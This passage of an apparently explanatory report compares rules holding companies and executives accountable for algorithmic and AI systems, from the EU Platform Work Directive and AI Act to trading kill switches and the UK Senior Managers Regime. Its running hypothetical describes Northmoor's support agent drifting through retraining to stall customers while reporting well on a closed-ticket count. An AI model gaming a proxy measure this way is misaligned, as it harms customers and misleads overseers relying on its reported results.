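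*Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report by Sterling, gives Uber's defence that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated a permanent deactivation. The regulator disputes the second claim, so the appeal may depend on what Uber's records show about who made each decision. Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, saying it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and one reason for deactivation, and excludes drivers who lost income during a temporary suspension. The regulator based the fine on Uber's annual turnover, which makes it large enough for executives to notice, but drivers receive none of it. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

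A Milan court intervened more directly in 2026 by placing the Italian arms of Glovo and Deliveroo under judicial supervision over labour exploitation. Supervision can affect how a company currently manages its workers, whereas the Dutch fine came at least four years after the suspensions.

### The Platform Work Directive

Courts had to decide these cases under laws on discrimination and data. In 2024, the European Union adopted the Platform Work Directive, which regulates algorithmic management directly. It covers digital labour platforms, which are companies that organise paid work at a customer's request through an app or website and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. The directive's duties apply to a platform even if an outside supplier, such as Larkfield, runs the software.

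| Power | What a platform must do | What it still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the objective | State the aim of its monitoring; put no undue pressure on workers | What the system is for |
| Controlling the memory | Avoid certain kinds of data; let workers take their ratings elsewhere | Which other data to use, within the GDPR |
| Changing the reward function | Disclose the main parameters and their relative importance; consult on substantial changes | The formula |
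| Stopping the system | Let overseers override decisions; have a human decide on suspensions and dismissals | In most cases, whether to halt the whole system |

The clearest limits are on memory. A platform's automated systems may not process data on workers' emotions or private conversations, collect data while workers are not working, predict whether they will join a union or a strike, or infer characteristics such as health or religion. These limits apply even if workers consent, because workers who depend on a platform cannot freely refuse.

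The closest thing in the directive to a reward function is the set of parameters a platform's decision-making system uses. The platform must tell workers the main parameters, how much each one counts, and how their own behaviour affects the result. It must do this by their first working day and before any change that affects their working conditions. Workers' representatives receive a fuller account and can have an expert examine it. If the platform has more than 250 workers in the country, it pays the expert's reasonable costs.

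These rules suit a formula that people edit occasionally. If a system retrains every week, the list of parameters may stay the same while their effects change. Suppose a platform correctly reports in January that delivery time counts for 30% of a rider's ranking and customer ratings for 70%. By June, training has reversed these weights without any manager editing them. The January notice is now wrong, and the platform should issue a new one if the change affects working conditions. It is less clear when this drift becomes a "substantial change" that requires consultation, or which of 20 small updates should have triggered that consultation.

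The directive lets overseers appointed by the platform stop individual decisions. They must have the competence, training and authority to override the software, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. These rules give overseers better protection than on-call staff at a technology company usually have, and they address the fault that the Amsterdam court found in Uber's reviews. But the authority to override software does not ensure good decisions. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could reject a model's recommendations and still discriminated.

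A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, name a contact person who can discuss it, and answer a request for review within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) of Human Rights Watch, in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, describe a survey of platform workers in Texas that suggests why these rules matter. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared.

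The directive's deadlines for answering a review request and correcting an unlawful decision can conflict. Suppose a platform suspends a courier on 1 March and she asks for a review on 10 March. The platform has until 24 March to reply, but the directive, read literally, requires it to correct an unlawful decision within two weeks of making it, which is by 15 March. National laws will have to settle which date applies.

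Platforms must also evaluate the effects of their systems at least every two years, with workers' representatives. Software that changes weekly could change many times between evaluations. If an evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination or a violation of rights, the platform must take steps to prevent a recurrence, which can include changing the system or stopping its use.

### Decisions that are hard to trace

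Review works best when there is a single decision to dispute, such as a suspension. *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work* (Wang, 2026) describes freelancers who stay on a platform while invitations from clients gradually stop. The cause could be a lower ranking, weaker demand or a change in the freelancer's own profile, and the freelancer can't see which.

Wang proposes records that link changes in ranking to dates, types of job and the work available at the time. Suppose a translator's invitations fall from 40 a month to 24, while translation jobs on the platform fall by 20%. Weaker demand would explain a fall to 32, so a reviewer would ask why the translator lost the other eight. Only the platform holds the figures for this comparison. The directive lets courts order a platform to disclose relevant evidence, including confidential information, but a translator has to suspect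 a problem before going to court.

Protection also depends on a worker's legal status. Self-employed workers have most of the rights over data and automated decisions, but the rules on consultation and undue pressure cover only people in an employment relationship. Wang points out that some self-employed people count as "business users" under another EU law, which gives them a separate complaints procedure instead of the directive's right to review. To reduce disputes about status, the directive presumes that a person is an employee if the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise.

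### Who chooses the objective

The directive does not give workers or regulators a vote on what a system should achieve. A platform must state the aim of its monitoring, but not the aim of the systems that assign work, set pay or suspend accounts. For example, a courier may learn that delivery time counts for 30% of her ranking, but not whether the platform wants to deliver hotter food or use fewer couriers.

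Consultation comes closest to giving workers' representatives influence over a system's objective, because they can ask why a platform wants the system before it is introduced. The platform must discuss the change with them but does not need their agreement. The ban on undue pressure would probably rule out a delivery target that couriers could meet only by riding dangerously, but the platform can otherwise decide how to rank speed, earnings and growth.

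There is a reasonable argument for letting the company choose the objective, since it bears the commercial risk and knows its market. But the Bologna judgment shows how much can depend on that choice. Deliveroo wanted riders to turn up for their shifts, and a reliability score served that aim well. Telling riders exactly how the score worked would not have helped those who were ill.

### After the deadline of 2 December 2026

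According to Haász (2026) on the Hungarian news site 444, only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had implemented the directive by the deadline. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive. Simet and Bacciarelli report that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

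The delay matters because a worker usually cannot enforce a directive against a private company until national law implements it. Until then, couriers can still use the GDPR, as the drivers did against Uber, but they do not have the new rights to consultation or to overseers with protected authority. The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments that are late, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for delaying a law on whistleblowers.

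On deadline day, the Commission urged governments to implement the directive "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*). Unions are worried about the timing of the national laws, and they warn that some countries plan to weaken existing labour law (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*), although the directive forbids governments from using it to justify lower protection. In Greece, 14 delivery unions asked the labour ministry in October for stronger safeguards (Simits, 2026, *Delivery workers demand stronger protections*).

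Platforms mainly want to keep their workers self-employed. In 2024, Uber called for national laws that protect workers "while maintaining the independence they prefer", as quoted by the Luxembourg outlet Delano. Some workers value that independence, but it also saves the platform the cost of employing them. A law may not change a company's practice quickly. Spain's Rider Law of 2021 made food couriers employees and set rules on algorithmic transparency, yet Glovo, the largest platform there, continued to use self-employed riders, according to EUobserver. Spanish authorities are now seeking about €450 million from the company in contributions and fines.

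### Other workplaces

Most of the firms in the OECD's survey use software to manage staff, but the directive does not cover ordinary warehouses or call centres. Workers there can rely on the GDPR and, for some systems, the EU AI Act. The European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* says the directive contains the EU's first algorithmic transparency duties, and argues that algorithmic management in general should be transparent and subject to human oversight.

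The European Parliament supports turning that position into law for all employers, and in December 2025 it asked the Commission to propose rules on algorithmic management at work. The Commission had begun consulting employers and unions on the subject that month as it prepared a Quality Jobs Act. Neither the request nor the consultation imposes duties on employers. Outside the EU, the International Labour Organization adopted a convention on platform work in June 2026, but Wang found that no country had ratified it by early November.

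### Which person must answer

These rulings and rules make it harder for a company to blame its software. In Bovens's terms, they give workers a forum. But the company is almost always the party that must answer. The Bologna order names Deliveroo's Italian company, and the Dutch fine names two Uber companies. Published accounts of the fine do not identify who decided to automate the suspensions, who set the rating at which drivers lost their accounts, or who could have changed either decision.

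It is sometimes unclear which company is accountable. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) examines food delivery in Germany, where platforms use subcontractors to employ riders. Bronowicka and Kocher support a suggestion from the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's states, to require platforms to employ riders directly. The directive requires national law to identify who has an employer's obligations, and suggests making platforms and subcontractors jointly liable where appropriate. Under joint liability, a rider could claim from the platform that controls the algorithm even if a subcontractor signed the contract.

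The directive creates two roles inside the company, the overseer and the contact person, and neither has to be the person who chose the formula. The contact person needs enough authority to explain a decision, but doesn't need the authority to change the rule behind it. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) criticises those two laws for saying too little about how human overseers fit into an organisation's governance. The directive improves on them by protecting overseers from dismissal, but it does not require a platform to connect overseers to whoever sets the target.

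A platform could itself report which rules led to the suspensions its overseers reverse. If overseers reverse 60 of 200 suspensions in a month and 45 of the 60 result from the same fraud rule, the executive who approved the rule should have to explain why it remains in use. Without such a report, overseers could keep correcting the same mistake every month without anyone changing the rule.

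## Rules that name a responsible person or require a means to stop

A law can require an executive to sign for the controls on a company's system, give a manager a personal duty to prevent harm, or give an employee the authority to intervene. It can also require a means to stop the system without naming a responsible person. Financial regulators have used these methods for a decade or more, partly because trading software can lose money faster than anyone can react.

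### Trading: limits, signatures and a kill switch

The US Market Access Rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2010, covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. A broker must have controls that reject an order before it reaches the exchange if the order would breach a preset credit or capital limit, or if its price or size looks mistaken. With narrow exceptions, these controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The broker can buy the software from a vendor, but it cannot let the vendor or a customer control the limits.

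The broker must also review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply and that the review took place. An automatic limit blocks a bad order even if nobody is watching, but certification can only influence what people do beforehand. Knight Capital's chief executive signed a certificate five months before the firm's router failed.

An EU regulation on algorithmic trading, which has applied since 2018, requires investment firms to have a "kill functionality" that lets them immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue they use. The firm must be able to tell which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. Compliance staff must always have access to the kill function or be able to reach somebody who does. Under such a rule, Siddiqui would always know whom to call about Northmoor's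 agent, but that person could still refuse to stop it.

Cancelling orders does not undo completed trades. Suppose a faulty algorithm sends 1,000 orders a second and the market fills 90% of them at once. After a minute, the firm can cancel the 6,000 unfilled orders but is left with 54,000 trades. The regulation therefore also requires limits on the price, value and volume of orders, and an automatic shut-off after an algorithm has repeated a strategy a set number of times. The algorithm then stays off until a designated employee turns it back on, so the firm has to decide in advance who may restart it.

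The same regulation also requires a person designated by senior management to authorise each new algorithm and each substantial update, which comes close to naming who may change a reward function. As under the Platform Work Directive, it is unclear when many small rounds of retraining add up to a substantial update.

### Bank models in the United States

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies replaced the guidance on model risk that banks had used since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns data into estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default.

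Under the guidance, a well-run bank identifies who is responsible for each key activity, from development to monitoring. It also subjects its models to "effective challenge", or criticism by experts with enough knowledge, independence and "organizational standing and influence to effect any change". That is a demanding test for an overseer, and Siddiqui, who can only recommend a pause, lacks the standing to meet it.

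A bank should also monitor the results of a vendor's model and try to understand the model, even if the vendor keeps the code and data secret. Validation normally comes before a model's first use. If an urgent business need makes that impossible, the bank should explain the model's limitations to the people concerned and consider restricting its use.

However, the guidance contains no enforceable standards. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers a credit-scoring model that retrains every month, but not an agent that reads loan applications and acts on them. There is a reason for the exclusion, since advice written for models that produce estimates may fit agents badly, but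 it leaves banks with the least guidance on the systems that are newest to them.

### Britain's Senior Managers Regime

Britain's Senior Managers Regime makes named individuals answerable to a regulator. It has applied to banks since 2016 and now covers most financial firms. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a regulatory requirement in a manager's area, the regulator can take action against that manager, but it must prove that he or she did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take.

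A case about ordinary software shows how the duty works. In 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new IT platform run by a sister company, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank managed its outsourcing risks properly, including the risk that the supplier was not ready. An executive who relies on a vendor's assurance about an AI system could face the same criticism.

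According to DLA Piper's *FCA and PRA AI Update*, AI in larger firms falls within the responsibilities of the heads of operations and risk. But every senior manager must also take reasonable steps to control their own part of the business, including its use of AI. If Northmoor were an insurer and Dunne a senior manager, she could not avoid questions by pointing to the head of technology. Wolski would probably be too junior to be a senior manager, so Dunne would have to answer under the regime for the formula he wrote.

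### What counts as reasonable steps for AI

The duty is hard to apply to AI because few precedents show how much checking is enough. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded that British financial authorities were not doing enough about the risks of AI. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*, the committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers, to publish practical guidance by the end of the year. The guidance was to cover consumer protection and the level of assurance the FCA expects from senior managers when AI causes harm.

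The FCA's reply to the TSC's report referred to its 2024 explanation of how its existing rules apply to AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that regulators do not plan to write special AI rules for finance, and the FCA instead promised examples of good and poor practice.

In July, a review that Sheldon Mills led for the FCA found that the Senior Managers Regime works well when AI supports a human decision but comes under strain when a system acts within set limits and people only watch it (Regulation Tomorrow, *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI*, 2026). Mills recommended clearer guidance on reasonable steps and better tools for testing and monitoring AI.

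The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) followed on 19 October. Its examples cover the treatment of customers, governance and accountability, and how firms keep operating during disruption, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026). On 24 November, the FCA added a page for firms, technology providers and social media platforms that develop AI agents for finance. The page's main message, as reported in Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026), is that a firm and its senior managers remain bound by their regulatory obligations when they use an agent.

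The FCA therefore met the Committee's deadline, but lawyers disagree about how much it clarified. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, says in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the October findings reveal little about what the regulator expects. The November message confirms who is responsible, but the Committee also wanted to know how much assurance a manager needs. Examples can help answer that, but only for systems similar to those they describe. For an agent like Northmoor's, a useful example would state whether a manager must see how the agent behaves when it cannot solve a customer's problem, or may rely on an engineer's report that it works.

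The FCA has also proposed to let firms appoint some senior managers by notifying it instead of seeking its prior approval. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* fear that unsuitable people could be appointed. The proposal concerns who checks managers before appointment, which is separate from their duty to take reasonable steps afterwards.

Vendors are mostly outside the regime. The Treasury can designate an important supplier as a "critical third party", which brings it under the regulators' oversight. In April, the Treasury expected to make its first decisions in 2026. A supplier the size of Larkfield would probably not qualify, so a financial firm that relied on Larkfield would have to write any right to question it into their contract.

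### The EU AI Act

The strictest duties in the EU AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants, manage workers or assess people's credit. The Act divides these duties between providers, which develop a system or put it on the market, and deployers, which use it in their work.

The law requires a provider to have an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff, but the provider decides who holds each one. The provider must also design the system so that people can understand its limitations, disregard its output and interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The system must halt in a safe state, so the provider has to consider what stopping it will break.

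A deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and support them. It must also monitor the system, and must suspend use and inform the provider if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a serious enough risk. These duties make it harder to appoint an overseer without power, though power alone did not prevent discrimination in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. Unlike a British senior manager, the overseer has no personal duty to a regulator under the Act. The Act's fines for breaking these obligations are aimed at providers and deployers, which are usually organisations, and can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

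Some provisions concern memory and reward. Providers and deployers must retain the automatic logs they control for at least six months, so Larkfield's 90-day limit would be too short for a high-risk system. If a system continues to learn in use, the provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later operation. The provider's technical documentation must also state "what the system is designed to optimise for".

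That last requirement would oblige a provider to write down its reward in some form. But the documentation is mainly for authorities and the bodies that assess the system. A deployer receives instructions for use, which may not include the reward formula. If the provider describes planned changes at the first assessment, it does not need a new assessment when the system later changes as described. This is practical for weekly retraining, but the assessor has to judge the retraining process before most of the resulting versions exist.

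None of these high-risk duties applied in December 2026. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment. For AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, they now apply from 2 August 2028. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) confirms that the delay covers both providers and deployers. A slightly revised duty to support AI literacy among staff already applies to both.

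The law also has a grace period for systems already on the market, and the amendment clarified its scope, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. These systems generally come under the high-risk duties only if their design changes significantly after the application date. Lawyers will therefore have to decide when retraining amounts to a change in design, and a provider could have a reason to call even a large change routine.

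### A board's duty to monitor

In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, company law requires directors to oversee the business. This duty comes from the *Caremark* decision of 1996, and the state's supreme court set out the conditions for liability in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors are liable if they utterly failed to set up a system for reporting risks to them, or if they had one and consciously failed to monitor it. In either case, they must have known they were not doing their job.

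The judge in *Caremark* called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law". Shareholders have to show bad faith, not just carelessness. Because they sue on the company's behalf, they must usually also explain why the board could not fairly decide whether to sue its own members. A claim that the company had no reporting system can fail if it had even a poor one. After hackers compromised software sold by SolarWinds, investors alleged that its full board had gone about two years without discussing cybersecurity. The court dismissed the case in 2022 because the alleged failures did not amount to bad faith.

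Some claims get further when a risk is central to the business. In 2019, Delaware's supreme court let shareholders sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board had no system for monitoring food safety. In 2021, another court let a claim proceed against Boeing's directors after two 737 MAX crashes. The parties settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. In 2023, a court held in a case about McDonald's that officers also have a duty of oversight within their own areas, so the duty can apply to an executive like Dunne.

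None of these leading decisions concerns AI. The Boeing case is the closest, since flight-control software contributed to the crashes, but that software did not learn. The investors' case over Zillow's pricing algorithm is a different kind of claim, about what the company told the market.

If Northmoor were a Delaware company, a claim over the ticket agent would probably fail. Its board received reports, although they counted closed tickets instead of solved problems. Trusting a bad measure is not necessarily bad faith. The claim would be stronger if Siddiqui had told the board that the agent was stalling customers and the directors had knowingly done nothing. A board cannot safely refuse all information, but the law gives it little reason to check whether the figures measure the right thing.

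### Singapore's framework for AI agents

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It covers the agents that the American guidance leaves out, but it is voluntary. It advises firms to decide first which tasks suit an agent, then limit the agent's tools, data and autonomy. It also advises them to divide responsibility among senior decision-makers, product teams, security staff and users, and to set out suppliers' duties in contracts.

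The framework recommends human approval at important points, such as before irreversible actions, and a way to take a faulty agent offline. It also warns that people may approve too readily once an agent has been reliable for a while. Firms should test agents before release, introduce them gradually and monitor them afterwards.

The division of responsibility with Larkfield would be the most useful part for Northmoor. The framework is voluntary, so Larkfield does not have to accept that division, and a small client may have little bargaining power. But Northmoor can cite the framework as a public document in the negotiation, and a court might later treat it as evidence of what a careful firm would have done.

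### The case for personal liability

Most of these rules leave the company to pay when something goes wrong. Giorgos Tsetis (2026) argues that this is too weak, because penalties are often a small fraction of a company's turnover and become "just another line item". Tsetis invests in AI companies, including Anthropic and xAI, and co-founded a hair supplement company. He says personal liability made him look for risks that were not on a safety checklist and make sure problems reached him early. At the end of September 2026, leaders of several large AI companies signed an accord at the White House on risk controls, audits and board oversight, but he notes that it is voluntary.

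A personal fine can change someone's incentives when a company fine would not, but it does little if regulators rarely enforce it. Suppose Dunne will lose a £20,000 bonus if she delays a launch for testing, and skipping the tests adds a 10% chance of serious harm. If harm leads to a £5 million fine for the company and she owns 0.1% of its shares, skipping the tests costs her £500 on average. A personal fine of £300,000 would raise that to £30,000, which is more than the bonus. But if the regulator pursues only one case in ten, the average personal fine falls to £3,000, and she again does better by skipping the tests. Damage to her reputation could change the result.

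Tsetis would hold executives liable for knowingly releasing a dangerous system, underfunding safety teams, ignoring warnings or hiding problems, but not for every failure. This protects people who made honest mistakes. But because liability depends on what executives know, one who hears nothing is safer than one who asks, which works against Tsetis's aim of bringing problems to the top early. A duty to take reasonable steps avoids this, since a careful manager would have asked, but it makes the law's requirements less certain.

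A manager who does not know what a regulator will consider reasonable may commission reports and collect signatures mainly to show that she did something. The staff who write the reports then have less time to test the system. Regulators can reduce this problem by asking for evidence of what the manager learned and changed. For example, a record that Dunne tested the agent on ten unsolvable tickets, saw it stall and had the formula corrected is more convincing than a 200-page assessment she signed without reading.

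Another objection is that a firm could appoint a chief AI officer to take the blame while others control the budget and the launch date. The British regime makes this harder because a manager's responsibilities are set out in a written statement before anything goes wrong. But the firm writes the statement, and it can still give a difficult system to a manager with little influence. A regulator would have to compare the statement with the record of who approved the objective and the reward.

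It would also be unfair to hold people liable for what they could not control, and American food and drug law shows one way to avoid this. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who had been fined $250 over rats in one of the company's warehouses. He had delegated the problem to subordinates. The prosecution had to prove that his position gave him the authority to prevent or correct the violation, but not that he intended it. Executives can argue in their defence that they were powerless to prevent or correct a violation.

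Applied to an AI system, this test would focus on the risk an executive could control, much as Himmelreich does. Dunne could have delayed the launch or demanded a different reward, so she would struggle to claim she was powerless. The on-call engineer, who could only give advice, would have a good defence. Conviction without proof of intent is harsh, and it is easier to justify for rats in a warehouse, which a company knows how to prevent, than for a learning system whose failures experts still do not fully understand. For AI, there is a stronger case for civil penalties on executives who had authority and did not take reasonable steps, with criminal liability reserved for those who knowingly exposed people to serious danger.

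### Which of the four powers the rules cover

The table below compares the duties each rule attaches to each power. The British regime has the same entry in every column because it regulates the manager's conduct in general.

| Rule | Setting the objective | Controlling the memory | Changing the reward function | Stopping the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Market Access Rule | No specific duty | No duty about what software learns | Yearly review of the controls, not of the trading strategy | Automatic limits under the broker's control |
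| EU algorithmic trading regulation | No specific duty | Records linking each order to an algorithm and a trader, desk or client | A designated person authorises substantial updates | Cancellation of all open orders; automatic shut-off |
| US bank guidance (not enforceable; excludes AI agents) | A clear statement of the model's purpose | Documentation and a list of models | Validation and challenge by independent experts | Limits on use |
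| UK Senior Managers Regime | Reasonable steps | Reasonable steps | Reasonable steps | Reasonable steps |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 at the earliest) | The provider states the intended purpose | Logs for at least six months; less risk from biased feedback | The provider documents what the system optimises and any planned changes | A safe halt; overseers with authority |
| Delaware duty of oversight | Left to the board's business judgement | A system for reporting risks to the board | No specific duty | No deliberate neglect of known warnings |
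| Singapore's framework (voluntary) | Choice of suitable tasks | Limits on the data an agent can use | Testing and monitoring, with no named approver | Human checkpoints; a way to take the agent offline |

The rules on stopping a system are the most concrete, probably because an inspector can check whether a switch works. Memory and reward changes are only partly covered. Several rules require records of what a system did, but none specifically makes a person responsible for finding and correcting what the system has wrongly learned, such as the Northmoor agent's note about refunds. The Platform Work Directive's limits on data about workers do not assign that responsibility either.

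EU rules partly cover changes to the reward. A trading firm must designate an approver, and a provider of high-risk AI must document what its system optimises. Both duties work best when someone deliberately edits the reward formula, but Northmoor's agent got worse through retraining alone. The rules also leave gaps around the objective, because a firm can state a system's purpose without recording who chose it or which aim takes priority when two conflict.

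Most of the rules in the table would not apply to Northmoor either, as it is a British broadband company. It is not a bank or a broker, and answering customers' messages is not on the EU's list of high-risk uses. Its directors have a general duty of care, and data protection law covers its customers' personal data. The contract Dunne signed determines whether she can see Larkfield's scoring or have the vendor stop a week's training.
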